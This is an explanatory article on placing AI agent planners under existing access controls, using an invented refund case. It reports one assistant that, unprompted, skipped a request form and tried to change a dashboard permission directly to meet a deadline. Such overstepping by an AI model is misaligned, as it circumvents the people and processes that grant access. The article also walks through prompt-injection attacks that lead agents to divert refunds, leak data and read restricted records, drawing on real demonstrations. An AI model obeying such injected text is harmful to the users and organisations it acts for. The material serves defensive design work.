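# Placing an AI planner under existing access controls instead of giving it privileged access

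## Two ways to connect a planner to an organisation's systems

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot issue a refund by itself. Organisations that want a model to do office work therefore connect it to tools, which are ordinary software such as a database query, a payment interface or a mail server. The model then acts as a planner, which decides which tool to call next and with which arguments. Conventional software called the orchestration layer receives each proposed call, has it checked and carries it out. Vendors usually sell the planner and the orchestration layer together as an "AI agent".

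Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information. Reading therefore counts as well as writing, although a bad write usually does more harm. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

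Most of the systems behind such tools already have access rules, written for employees and programs. Whoever connects a planner to them has to decide whether its calls will use the planner's own rights or those of the person who made the request.

### A refund request

In this invented example, Ana works in Sales and asks her company's assistant to deal with a complaint. The assistant should read complaint ticket 812, read account record 77, refund $120 to the customer's original card and email the customer a confirmation. The company's rules allow Ana to refund up to $500, read Sales contracts and email anyone, but not to read Finance invoices.

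To start, the orchestration layer sends the model Ana's request along with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each step that follows as

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

The model f produces the next action aₜ from the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr of earlier actions and their results, and a memory M that persists between sessions. After two steps, the trajectory contains the text of the ticket and the account record. At the third step, the model outputs structured text naming the refund tool, the amount of $120 and the original card, but no money has moved yet. The orchestration layer parses this text and sends a request with a credential to the payment service, which accepts or refuses it. The service's response becomes part of the trajectory, which the model then uses to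 propose the next action, the confirmation email.

The model's next action depends on both p, which Ana wrote, and the ticket, which the customer wrote. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text in a document, message or tool result as an instruction. Ticket 812 contains hidden instructions for four actions that Ana never requested.

| Harmful act | What the hidden text asks for | Does Ana hold the rights it needs? |
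|---|---|---|
| The invoice read | Read a Finance invoice | No |
| The diverted refund | Refund $450 to another account | Yes: the amount is under her $500 limit |
| The contract email | Send a Sales contract to an outside address | Yes: she may read Sales contracts and email anyone |
| The leaked note | Put the internal discount limit from record 77 into the confirmation | Yes: her task requires her to read the record and write to the customer |

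We assume that the injection succeeds and the planner proposes every one of these acts. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) also assumes that injection can succeed, and examines what the surrounding software does with the resulting call.

### Authentication, authorization and complete mediation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that person or program may take the requested action. When Ana signs in with her password, the company authenticates her, while the $500 ceiling is a matter of authorization. Security writers use "principal" for an entity, such as a person or program, that a system grants rights to and can hold accountable. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

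A check protects only the requests that go through it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes complete mediation among its eight design principles, which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Designers should also distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result must be updated whenever someone changes the rights. If Ana's manager lowers her limit to $100 while the assistant is still reading the ticket, an approval stored at the start of the session is wrong by the time the refund goes out.

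In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) counts least privilege among the staples of security practice. This is the rule that a component should hold only the rights its job needs. Smith places complete mediation among the principles that "failed to thrive".

Planners make it harder still because they choose their calls as they run, based on text that mixes instructions with material from outside. In a conventional program, a developer fixes in advance which function calls which, so a reviewer can trace the paths to the payment service in the code. Zhou and Zhang (2026) add in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that one action by an agent may affect several tools, other agents and external services. They conclude that each step from one of these to another needs its own access decision, since permission to open a document need not include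 permission to send it to anyone. In Ana's case, the contract email needs two such decisions, one when the assistant reads the contract and another when it emails it.

Two common measures can be mistaken for authorization. Tool exposure determines which tools a planner can see, and a schema rejects arguments of the wrong type. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a schema cannot distinguish an authorized account number from an attacker's if both are well formed. The diverted refund passes both measures because it uses a tool that the assistant is supposed to have, with a valid number and a valid account.

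### The planner's own rights, or the user's

A privileged planner makes its calls under its own broad account, whoever made the request. This is typically a service account, which belongs to a program and often has broad, long-lived rights. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, calls this approach "Agent-Auth" and recommends it where all users have the same level of access. The approach is simple to build, and the services behind the tools still check each request against the account's rights. If the account has read-only rights on a database, for instance, it cannot write to that database, whatever calls the model generates. But the database cannot distinguish Ana from a colleague in Finance, and its records attribute every action to the agent unless the developers log the users separately.

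Most companies have users with different rights, and the usual approach is to enforce those differences in the agent's code. The AWS guide *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a chat assistant that Sales and Finance share. Sales staff should see contracts and the sales pipeline, and Finance staff should see invoices and payment records. In the older pattern, the agent has credentials for all of this data, and its code filters every query according to who is asking. The guide calls this a single point of failure, because a bug in the filter or a successful injection exposes the whole dataset. Suppose Ana's assistant uses a service account that can read Sales and Finance records, issue refunds and send mail. With this privileged planner, all four harmful acts succeed. Security engineers would call the invoice read a confused deputy problem,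 in which someone induces a program to use its authority for a person who is not entitled to it.

A planner is subordinate when a component outside the model checks its calls against the rights of the person it acts for. That component can be the service that holds the data, if the call carries the user's identity, for example in a short-lived on-behalf-of token. It can also be an enforcement point, which is code that every call must pass through and that allows or refuses the call under a policy the planner cannot change. Either way, the planner is what AWS describes as "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". It chooses the steps but does not decide whether they are allowed.

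The second design has no settled name. Google's toolkit documentation lists it under "User Auth", while Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* uses the term "delegated authorization". Microsoft contrasts "delegated access" with "app-only access". These labels mostly describe whose identity a call carries, which is close to, but not the same as, whose rights limit it. One assistant can also mix the designs because, as Google notes, different tools in the same agent can use different identities. Ana's assistant might send the confirmation email as Ana and issue the refund under a service account. It would then be subordinate when sending the email and privileged when issuing the refund, and describing "the agent's permissions" as a single thing would hide that difference.

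People sometimes describe a subordinate planner as sitting "behind the trust boundary", which can mean two nearly opposite things. A trust boundary is the point where a system checks who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. Here, "behind" means subject to those checks. The phrase can also mean that the planner is inside a trusted network, where services accept requests because they come from an internal machine. Services would then trust the planner without good reason, and whoever wrote the hidden text in ticket 812 could use it to send requests from inside the company.

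Security architecture was already moving away from trust based on network location before AI planners arrived. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US standards institute NIST, directs protection at resources such as services and accounts, on the ground that network location is no longer the main thing that makes a resource secure. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) add that perimeter defences cannot detect how an agent that can issue refunds and change databases behaves internally. Mellafe Zuvic places the tools and the software that runs them inside the application's trust boundary, and the model outside it as an untrusted planner. The model's output deserves no more trust even if the model runs in the company's own data centre.

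### Reach

The difference between the designs can be put as a difference between sets. Let a planner's reach be the set of actions that would succeed if an attacker chose everything the planner outputs. Write A(agent) for the actions that the agent's own rights permit and A(user) for those that the user's rights permit. Siu and colleagues build the same separation into their model, a graph of permissions in which a user and an agent each have their own links to resources. For a privileged planner,

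reach = A(agent)

and for a subordinate planner,

reach ⊆ A(agent) ∩ A(user).

An action succeeds only if both the assistant and the person it acts for have permission to do it. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives this rule for any application that acts for a signed-in user. In its example, an application has permission to update every profile in an organisation, but a user who lacks the right to update other people's profiles still can't do so through the application. The assistant's own permissions also limit what it can do for a user. If Ana can open her payslip in the payroll system but the company never gave the assistant access to payroll, no injected text can make the assistant open the payslip.

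Each further rule intersects again. With rules that permit the sets P₁ to Pₙ,

reach ⊆ A(agent) ∩ A(user) ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

An intersection can only remove actions, so an extra rule cannot widen the planner's access, though a badly written one can block legitimate work. In Ana's case, the intersection removes the invoice read because it is outside A(user). The other three harmful actions use rights she holds, so they stay in the set unless some rule P removes them. For example, a rule that permits refunds only to the original card would remove the diverted refund. If the user is a finance director with access to nearly everything, intersecting with A(user) removes very little.

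Reach measures what could happen, not how likely it is. It also does not depend on why the planner went wrong. Mellafe Zuvic makes this point about injected text and about a model tampered with in training, because both end in a proposed call that the same policy blocks. The policy would also block a call that the planner proposed by honest mistake. The bound does not cover text that the model shows to the user directly, since no tool call is involved.

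The formula holds under two conditions. The first is complete mediation, which means that every path from the planner's output to an effect must pass through a check. If the assistant can also run code on a machine where someone left the service account's key, its reach is the bounded set plus everything that key permits, however strict the checks on the official route.

Mediation can also fail less visibly, when a check exists but tests for the wrong thing. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly and then issues a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service validates the credential without error and would deliver the summary to Bob. They state the requirement as

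α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, E the effects these let through, and α a translation of those effects into the policy's own terms. Put simply, whatever the machinery allows, the policy must allow as well. For Ana, a payment credential that says "may refund" and omits the $500 ceiling would break the requirement, unless some other check applied the ceiling before the request arrived.

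The second condition is that the planner cannot alter the rules. Injected text can change the account number in a proposed refund, but it must not be able to change the list of accounts that may receive refunds. Mellafe Zuvic applies this strictly, requiring that no part of the policy derive from model output, even when an administrator drafts it offline or the system refreshes it during a session. If a model writes the rule meant to confine it, an attacker who controls the model's output can write a rule that permits everything, and intersecting with the set of permitted actions then removes nothing.

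The same condition applies to the user's identity, because A(user) depends on who the user is. If the refund tool takes the employee's name as an argument and the planner fills it in, the hidden text can get the planner to enter the name of someone with a higher limit than Ana's. The tool has to get the name from Ana's signed-in session, by a route the planner cannot write to.

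## How a planner with its own broad account is misused

### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calls his account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

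SYSX also held BILL, the file containing the company's billing information. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information. If the user had tried to open BILL directly, the operating system would have refused.

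Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject file names outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject every name in SYSX, but some people might have legitimate access to that directory. It could reject BILL alone, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff added the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

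The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence. Its programmers intended the licence for writing the statistics and the user's authority for writing the debugging output. But the compiler could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file, so the operating system could not distinguish a write on the user's behalf from one on the compiler's own, and allowed the write if either authority permitted it. The compiler's reach was therefore A(compiler) ∪ A(user), whereas a subordinate planner's reach lies within the intersection of its own authority and the user's.

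Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use for a request. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would now fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had kinds of authority that did not concern files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with the right to use it.

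With a privileged planner, Ana's assistant has a simpler form of the same defect. When it requests an invoice from the Finance database, it sends the invoice number and the service account's credential. The service account's authority is the only one it can use, because Ana's authority never reaches the database.

### When the user lacks access and the agent has it

Siu and colleagues turn the problem into a condition on their permission graph. R is the set of permitted links, and (s₁, s₂) ∈ R means that s₁ may access s₂. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent's action accesses a resource s_target and

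(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

where s_user is the signed-in user who started the task. In their example, an employee asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The employee has no link to the HR database, but the agent has one because it performs administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee sees salaries that the database would have refused to show them directly. An HR manager who asked the same question would have a link of their own, so the same query by the same agent would not be an attack.

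Siu and colleagues say the attack works because the agent fails to recognize that it should act with the user's permissions. Training a model to recognize this might help, but the subordinate design does not depend on it. The condition covers actions in A(agent) but not in A(user), and a subordinate planner can take none of them. As long as every call passes through the check, the salary query fails whatever the model outputs.

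Taken literally, the condition also covers acts that nobody wants to prevent. Hardy's compiler wrote to STAT as the staff intended, using a right that its user lacked. The write to BILL was different because the user had chosen the file. As with STAT, Ana's assistant may need to record each refund in an audit log that she must not edit. A strict intersection of their permissions would block that entry, so the payment service should write it under its own authority, without letting the planner choose the log.

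The formula can also miss cases, because a link records access but not amounts. If s_target is the whole payment service, Ana has a link to it, so a $700 refund made through the service account would not count as an attack even though it exceeds her limit. The formula would count it only if the company treated refunds above $500 as a separate resource.

### Two cases under one name

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) uses "confused deputy" in a different sense, for cases where injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. This definition does not require that the user lack access. In the salary example, a signed-in employee gains the agent's rights, while in the diverted refund, the customer who wrote ticket 812 gains Ana's.

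An employee can gain an agent's rights without prompt injection or technical skill. Microsoft (2026) lists this risk for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, where an agent can run on the credentials of the person who built it. The listed consequences are privilege escalation and a bypass of separation of duties, the rule that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process. If a colleague in Finance builds an invoice assistant on her own login and shares it with Sales, Ana in Sales can read Finance invoices by asking for them. If the assistant instead accesses the invoice system under Ana's identity, the system denies her request.

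Siu and colleagues treat the diverted refund as indirect prompt injection, for which they give a separate condition:

s ∉ S_auth and Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 0

Here s is the source of the text that led the agent to act, S_auth is the set of currently authenticated sources, and o₀ is the user's objective. Hₐ is 1 if the action serves that objective and 0 otherwise. Both parts of the condition are necessary because an outside instruction can be harmless, as when a user asks an agent to follow a recipe that calls for baking at 350°F. The diverted refund meets both parts because the customer is not an authenticated source and sending $450 to another account does not serve Ana's request.

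The injection condition does not include the permission set R, so running the call with Ana's rights does not stop the diverted refund. It does stop the invoice read, which meets both the injection condition and the one for a confused deputy. But a company cannot simply program the injection condition into a check, because the condition depends on Hₐ and on tracing an action to the text that caused it. Siu and colleagues present both as ideal functions that real defences only approximate.

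A case at ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to large organisations, shows a risk that remains when agents run with a user's rights. The security company AppOmni found that an attacker could put text into a field that another user's agent would later read. The text could redirect a harmless task and enlist other agents on the same team. By default, these agents run with the rights of the user who started the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the text, so an attacker can use an administrator's rights if an administrator starts the interaction. The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow said the system works as intended and later updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. The reply describes the design fairly, because running with the user's rights was never a defence against text that the user did not write.

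David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable". On this view, developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a model. Hardy's compiler could be fixed because its programmers knew which authority each write should use and needed only a way to state it. A planner has no equivalent line of code to correct, because the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), adds that permissions fixed at sign-in stay in force after outside text has corrupted the agent's plan.

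David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This would cover the case that carrying Ana's identity does not. After reading ticket 812, the assistant would have only the customer's rights, so the diverted refund would fail. The legitimate $120 refund would also fail, because customers cannot issue refunds to themselves. Someone would have to divide the task so that one part of the system reads the ticket and another issues the refund.

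### A support ticket and a database account

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responds to a demonstration on the company's own database product. The research group General Analysis set up a database with row-level security, which limits the rows each user may see. A coding assistant had access to the database through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to models. A developer asked the assistant to list recent support tickets, one of which contained hidden instructions. The assistant read a private table and copied its contents into the ticket, where the attacker could see them.

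Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the researchers' explanation that the assistant used an account called service_role, which bypasses all row-level security. Supabase responds that MCP does not bypass these rules and the database still enforces them, but concedes that the server ran with higher privilege in this case. Both claims can be true, since a database can enforce its rules on every ordinary user and exempt one account. Supabase also states that no customer had reported a leak of this kind, so the case is a demonstration rather than a known breach.

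Carrying the user's identity may not have helped. A developer who administers a database can usually read its private tables, so the assistant would probably have reached the same data under the developer's account. The ticket's author was the one who lacked access. An account limited to the ticket tables would have stopped the attack regardless of who made the request.

Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which prevents the attacker from using the database to get data out. The company still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode. Its engineers had also wrapped query results in warnings to the model and tried classifiers to detect dangerous content. They found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data.

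### What agent frameworks check before a tool runs

Developers often take their orchestration layer from a framework, a library that handles the exchange between model and tools. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited three of them: LangChain with its sister project LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. The audit covered specific public versions of the source code and looked for code that checks the actual argument values of a model's tool call against a policy, and refuses the call when in doubt, before the tool acts. In all three, this check happens only if the developer adds it.

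In LangChain and LangGraph, the code looks up the tool's name in a table, usually checks the form of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value does not reliably block it. They can also add a step that asks a person for approval, which is off by default. LlamaIndex does a similar lookup. If the model names a tool that does not exist, the code returns an error to the model and does not treat it as a security event. Stripe's toolkit offers keys with restricted rights and a fixed list of permitted actions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, customer and other values the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic could not inspect any checks that Stripe's remote server may add.

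Such a code path would let the diverted refund through, because it never compares the receiving account with the customer's original card. The planner has supplied both the action and the only evidence that it is allowed. Authorization needs at least one fact from outside the planner, such as who is signed in or which accounts may receive money.

Mellafe Zuvic also ran the LangChain path against a mock merchant system, using a fixed output to stand in for a compromised model's. The output proposed a call to replace the merchant's payout account with an attacker's, and LangChain executed it. Mellafe Zuvic's own policy check, ScopeGate, refused the identical call. The test shows that the default path executes such a call, but not that any company relies on that path for payouts.

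### How often models attempt such calls

The gap matters more if models often propose unauthorized calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a separate test of 27 models with injected text that presents the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The test counted an attempt when a model issued an unauthorized call or output a planted marker. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models, the kind suited to high-volume work, and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. None of these attempts was an actual breach, because the tests ran in a sandbox that no payment or secret could leave.

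Individual models varied widely around the group means. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air made the attempt every time. Among the flagships, glm-5.2 had a rate of 0.087 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview had 0.000, while others were far above the average. The source gives no confidence interval for the comparison between the two groups.

In a related set of tests, the wording of an injection greatly affected how often models attempted the harmful action. The tests used one author's attacks, delivered in one way and in a single turn. Mistral-large attempted the action 2.7% of the time when the injection was crude and 45.9% of the time when it fitted the user's task. For gemma-3-12b-it, the rate rose from 0% to 57.1%. A company that tested its assistant only with crude attacks could therefore think it much safer than it is.

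The zero rate for gemini-3.1-pro-preview is weak support for buying a better model and skipping the checks, because it covers only the attacks in one benchmark. An attacker with time to adapt might find wording that works. A more resistant model lowers the frequency of attempts, but it doesn't reduce what a privileged planner can reach.

### A wider gap analysis

In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, the multi-agent frameworks CrewAI and AutoGen, and MCP's authorization specification. They looked for eight protections, including short-lived credentials, an audit trail, authority that can only narrow when one agent delegates to another, and decisions made outside the model. They ran only one of the four systems.

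| System | Method | Protections present by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Executed, with a script in place of the model | None of eight |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None of eight |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None of eight |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 | Read the specification | One in full, five in part |

MCP does better because its specification builds on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs limited access. Each token names the server it is for, so it can't be reused at another, and the server validates it outside the model. But the specification does not narrow authority at each step when agents pass work to one another. The ratings for MCP also involve judgement. It has partial key rotation and revocation but no audit trail in one of the paper's tables, and a partial audit trail but no key rotation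 or revocation in another.

Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, and their paper describes a product the company sells, LLM Shield, which adds controls of this kind. Readers can check their results for the frameworks because the code is public. They also compare a "default runtime", which fails against all four types of attack they tried, with their own authorization broker, which blocks them all. This comparison is harder to check because they have not released the broker. They also wrote the default runtime themselves, giving it one broad credential and leaving permission decisions to the model, so its failure follows from how they built it. Their agreement with Mellafe Zuvic is useful support, but the two audits overlap only on LangGraph.

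### Who is responsible for the missing check

Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks they examined claims to be an authorization system. Mellafe Zuvic describes framework defaults as documented design choices that leave authorization checks to the developer, and does not report them as vulnerabilities.

This division of work is reasonable up to a point, because the company's own systems hold Ana's $500 limit and the customer's card number, and LangGraph's code contains neither. A developer can build a subordinate planner on any of these frameworks if the tools forward Ana's identity to services that check it. Both audits examined defaults, not finished applications, so neither shows how many developers leave out the check.

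*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, covers 7,973 live servers. Over 40% exposed tools with no authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers that its researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw. Some of the open servers may offer nothing sensitive, but a server that does not check who is calling lets anyone who can reach it use whatever rights it has.

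The history of SQL injection, in which attackers enter database commands into web page fields, supports the case for safer defaults. David C recalls that these attacks peaked around 2010 and that better defaults made them rare only after a decade of compromises. No default setting can remove prompt injection in the same way, but a framework could block a refund tool from running until the developer supplies a policy for it.

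## Passing the user's identity through to the service that holds the data

A company's invoice system already decides which invoices each employee may open. The most direct way to hold a planner to those limits is to leave that decision with the invoice system and send it the planner's calls under the identity of the user, Ana. The orchestration layer then doesn't need a copy of the company's access rules, but at every call it needs proof that the request belongs to Ana's session. The planner must not be able to forge or alter that proof.

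### From sign-in to the service's decision

The proof is usually a token issued when Ana signs in through the company's identity provider, a login service such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which contain a list of named values, or claims, and a digital signature over the whole list. The claims typically identify the user, the provider that issued the token, the service that should accept it and the time it expires. If someone changes a claim, the signature no longer matches. A planner could output text that looks like a token for the finance director, but it could not produce a valid signature.

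When Ana asks for the refund, the chat application sends her token with her message. The platform that hosts the agent checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry time before it runs any agent code, so a request with a forged token never reaches the model. The planner then reads ticket 812 and proposes a refund. Before the orchestration layer calls the payment service, it exchanges Ana's token for a new one that only the payment service accepts. The payment service validates the new token, looks up Ana's $500 limit and accepts or refuses the refund.

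The planner affects only which tool is called and with what arguments. Ordinary code passes the tokens between components, so they never need to appear in text that the model reads or writes.

### Exchanging the user's token

If the orchestration layer forwarded Ana's original token to every service, all of them would have to accept the same token, and a compromised mail server could use its copy to request refunds in her name. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to avoid this. A program presents one token to an authorization server, the component that issues tokens, and receives another that suits the next service.

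The request must contain a subject token, which represents the person on whose behalf the program is asking. It can also name the target service and a scope, which is a list of permitted actions, such as reading or writing. The authorization server applies its policy for that target and may refuse the request. In one of the standard's examples, a front-end service exchanges the token it received for one that works at a single back-end address for 60 seconds.

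A program can name several scopes and several services in one request, which asks for every combination of them:

requested rights = scopes × services

Ana's assistant needs to read account records and issue refunds. If it requests "read" and "write" at both the customer database and the payment service, it also requests permission to change account records, which the task does not require. It can avoid this by making two separate exchanges, one for "read" at the customer database and one for "write" at the payment service.

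The service named in a token is its audience, and audience restriction means that a service rejects any token meant for another. Someone who steals Ana's payment token therefore can't use it at the mail server, but may well be able to use it at the payment service until it expires, because these are usually bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. According to Dantuluri and Sundi's comparison of standards, token exchange does not tie a token to its holder. That takes a further standard, such as mutual TLS or DPoP, which also requires the sender to prove that it holds a particular key.

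The authorization server should also check which program is asking for the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for other tokens.

A token exchange happens once, so revoking Ana's original token does not automatically cancel the new one. If the new token lists her department and she moves from Sales to Finance during the session, the token will be wrong until it expires. The payment service can avoid this problem with her refund limit by looking it up at each refund, so a company has reason to keep facts that change often in the service and put only her identity in the token.

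### Whether the token names the agent

Jones and colleagues use "impersonation" when the token that reaches the payment service identifies only Ana, so the service cannot distinguish the assistant from her. They use "delegation" when the token identifies Ana as the subject and the assistant as the actor, the party that acts for her.

| Claim in the token | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
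| Subject: whose request it is | Ana | Ana |
| Audience: where it is valid | Payment service | Payment service |
| Actor: who is acting | Absent | Refund assistant |

To request delegation, the program sends Ana's subject token and an actor token that identifies the assistant. The authorization server then decides whether to record both Ana and the assistant in the token it issues.

Ana's rights limit the call in either case, but the two forms differ in how a company can restrict the assistant further. Under delegation, the payment service can apply a separate rule to assistants, such as a $200 refund limit even when Ana may refund $500. Under impersonation, the call doesn't identify the assistant, so the service can't apply such a rule. The company has to limit the assistant earlier, when the authorization server decides which services and scopes to grant. The standard's optional may_act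 claim helps by naming the party allowed to act for the user.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a case where the distinction would matter. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had attacked it or told it to do so. In the design he recommends, the application identifies the caller as an assistant and refuses the change. If the application had received an impersonation token for an administrator, it would not have had that reason to refuse, because the request would have appeared to come from the administrator.

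The difference also affects investigations. If a customer disputes the $450 refund and the assistant used an impersonation token, the payment service's records show only that Ana issued it. With a delegation token, the records also show that the assistant was acting for her, but not why it did so.

When one agent passes work to another, a delegation token can list the earlier actors inside the entry for the current one. The standard requires services to ignore them when deciding on access, so the list serves only as a history. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal rather than an adopted standard, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications still lack a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token.

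### AWS's architecture for three data stores

In August 2026, AWS published an example architecture for the assistant that Sales and Finance share. It uses Amazon's identity provider, Cognito, and its hosting service for agents, AgentCore. When an employee signs in, a small program adds the employee's department to the tokens before Cognito issues them. AgentCore then checks the signature, expiry and issuer, and rejects anyone outside Sales and Finance before the agent's code starts.

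The customer records are in DynamoDB, a database that groups a table's records into partitions by a key, in this case the department. The AWS role under which the agent's code runs has no access to this table. To read a record, the code sends the employee's signed identity token to AWS's token service, which checks it, copies the department into a tag and returns temporary credentials with that tag. In the example, the credentials last 900 seconds. A permission policy compares the tag with the key of the partition the agent requests and, if they match, allows only read operations.

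If Ana's planner requests a Finance record, the policy denies the call, so the database never returns data that the agent would have to filter out. If an administrator forgets to permit tagging, the token service drops the tag without warning, but the setup still fails safely because the policy then denies every request.

Salesforce, a customer database run by another company, does not use AWS's permission system, so AgentCore makes a token exchange like the one described above. AgentCore gives the agent a token that is tied to both the user and the agent and works only inside AgentCore. The agent uses this token to request Salesforce access, and AgentCore sends the user's identity to Salesforce as the subject token. Salesforce matches that identity to an individual account and returns a token for that person. The agent can then run a query without a department filter, because Salesforce's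 sharing rules determine which records each user may see. The agent cannot request a token for someone else, because its AgentCore token is bound to the user who signed in.

The third store holds documents in Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, a text search service. Each document has a department label. The agent's code reads the employee's department from their token and adds a filter to every search so that it returns only documents with that label. But the search runs under the agent's own role, and AWS's permission system cannot check whether the filter is present. AWS describes this as enforcement in the application and suggests a separate document store for each department where a company needs stricter isolation.

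### How far AWS's claim holds

AWS says that when credentials are limited to the user's permissions, "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries." AWS is describing its own product, and its post reports no test attacks. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* repeats the claim and the caveat about documents, but adds no test either. The claim therefore rests on the design, and whether the design supports it differs among the three stores.

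| Store | What limits the call | If an attacker controls the planner's output | If an attacker controls the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Signed department tag and a permission policy | The user's department only | The same |
| Salesforce | Token for the individual and sharing rules | Records the user may see | The same |
| Documents | Filter added by the agent's code | The user's department only, if the code sets the filter | All departments |

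The argument is strong for DynamoDB and Salesforce because the limit depends on a signed token and on rules held outside the agent, and the model can't write either. The limit still works only if administrators have set those rules correctly. An attacker who controlled the agent's code could also use the tokens of other people whose requests passed through it, though each token would grant only that person's rights.

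The document store has weaker protection because a single bug in the filter would expose every department's documents. AWS wants the data to stay protected even when the agent has application bugs, and it criticises this same pattern when other designs use it for a whole database. The claim about prompts can still hold if the planner supplies only the search text, because an injection then cannot remove the filter. But if the assistant can run code that the planner writes, prompt manipulation may be enough to expose the documents, because that code could search under the agent's role without the filter.

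The boundary is also wider than AWS's phrase "the requesting user's permissions" suggests, because the DynamoDB policy restricts access by department. If Ana's company lets each salesperson see only the customers in one region, her assistant can still read every record in the Sales partition. AWS notes that a company could use role, region or project instead of department, but with this policy it would also have to partition the table by that value. Salesforce receives the individual user's identity and can apply narrower rules, although the example configures its sharing rules by department too.

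Another limit is that the example's Salesforce settings specify "Actor token: None". Jones and colleagues state that delegation is impossible without an actor token, so by their definition the agent impersonates the user, although AWS calls the exchange "user-delegated access". This does not expose additional records to an attacker, but the token does not identify the agent as an actor that Salesforce could restrict or record. Salesforce may still log which registered application obtained the token, and AgentCore has the identities of both user and agent, so an investigator could perhaps combine the two sets of logs.

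### The four harmful acts

Suppose Ana's company adopts this architecture, keeps its invoices, contracts and account records in the DynamoDB table, and uses payment and mail services that accept exchanged tokens. The hidden text in ticket 812 again makes the planner propose all four acts.

| Harmful act | Whose rights the service checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice read | Sales department's, through the tag | Refused: invoices are in the Finance partition |
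| The diverted refund | Ana's | Succeeds: $450 is under her limit |
| The contract email | Sales department's, then Ana's at the mail service | Succeeds: both steps are permitted |
| The leaked note | Sales department's, then Ana's at the mail service | Succeeds: both steps are permitted |

The payment service receives a valid token for Ana and a refund request within her limit, just as it would if she had typed the request herself. Surapani and colleagues explain that this is not enough because an authorization decision needs both a record of who passed authority to whom and a separate record of where the content behind an action came from. Ana's token belongs to the record of authority and doesn't show that the account number came from a customer's ticket.

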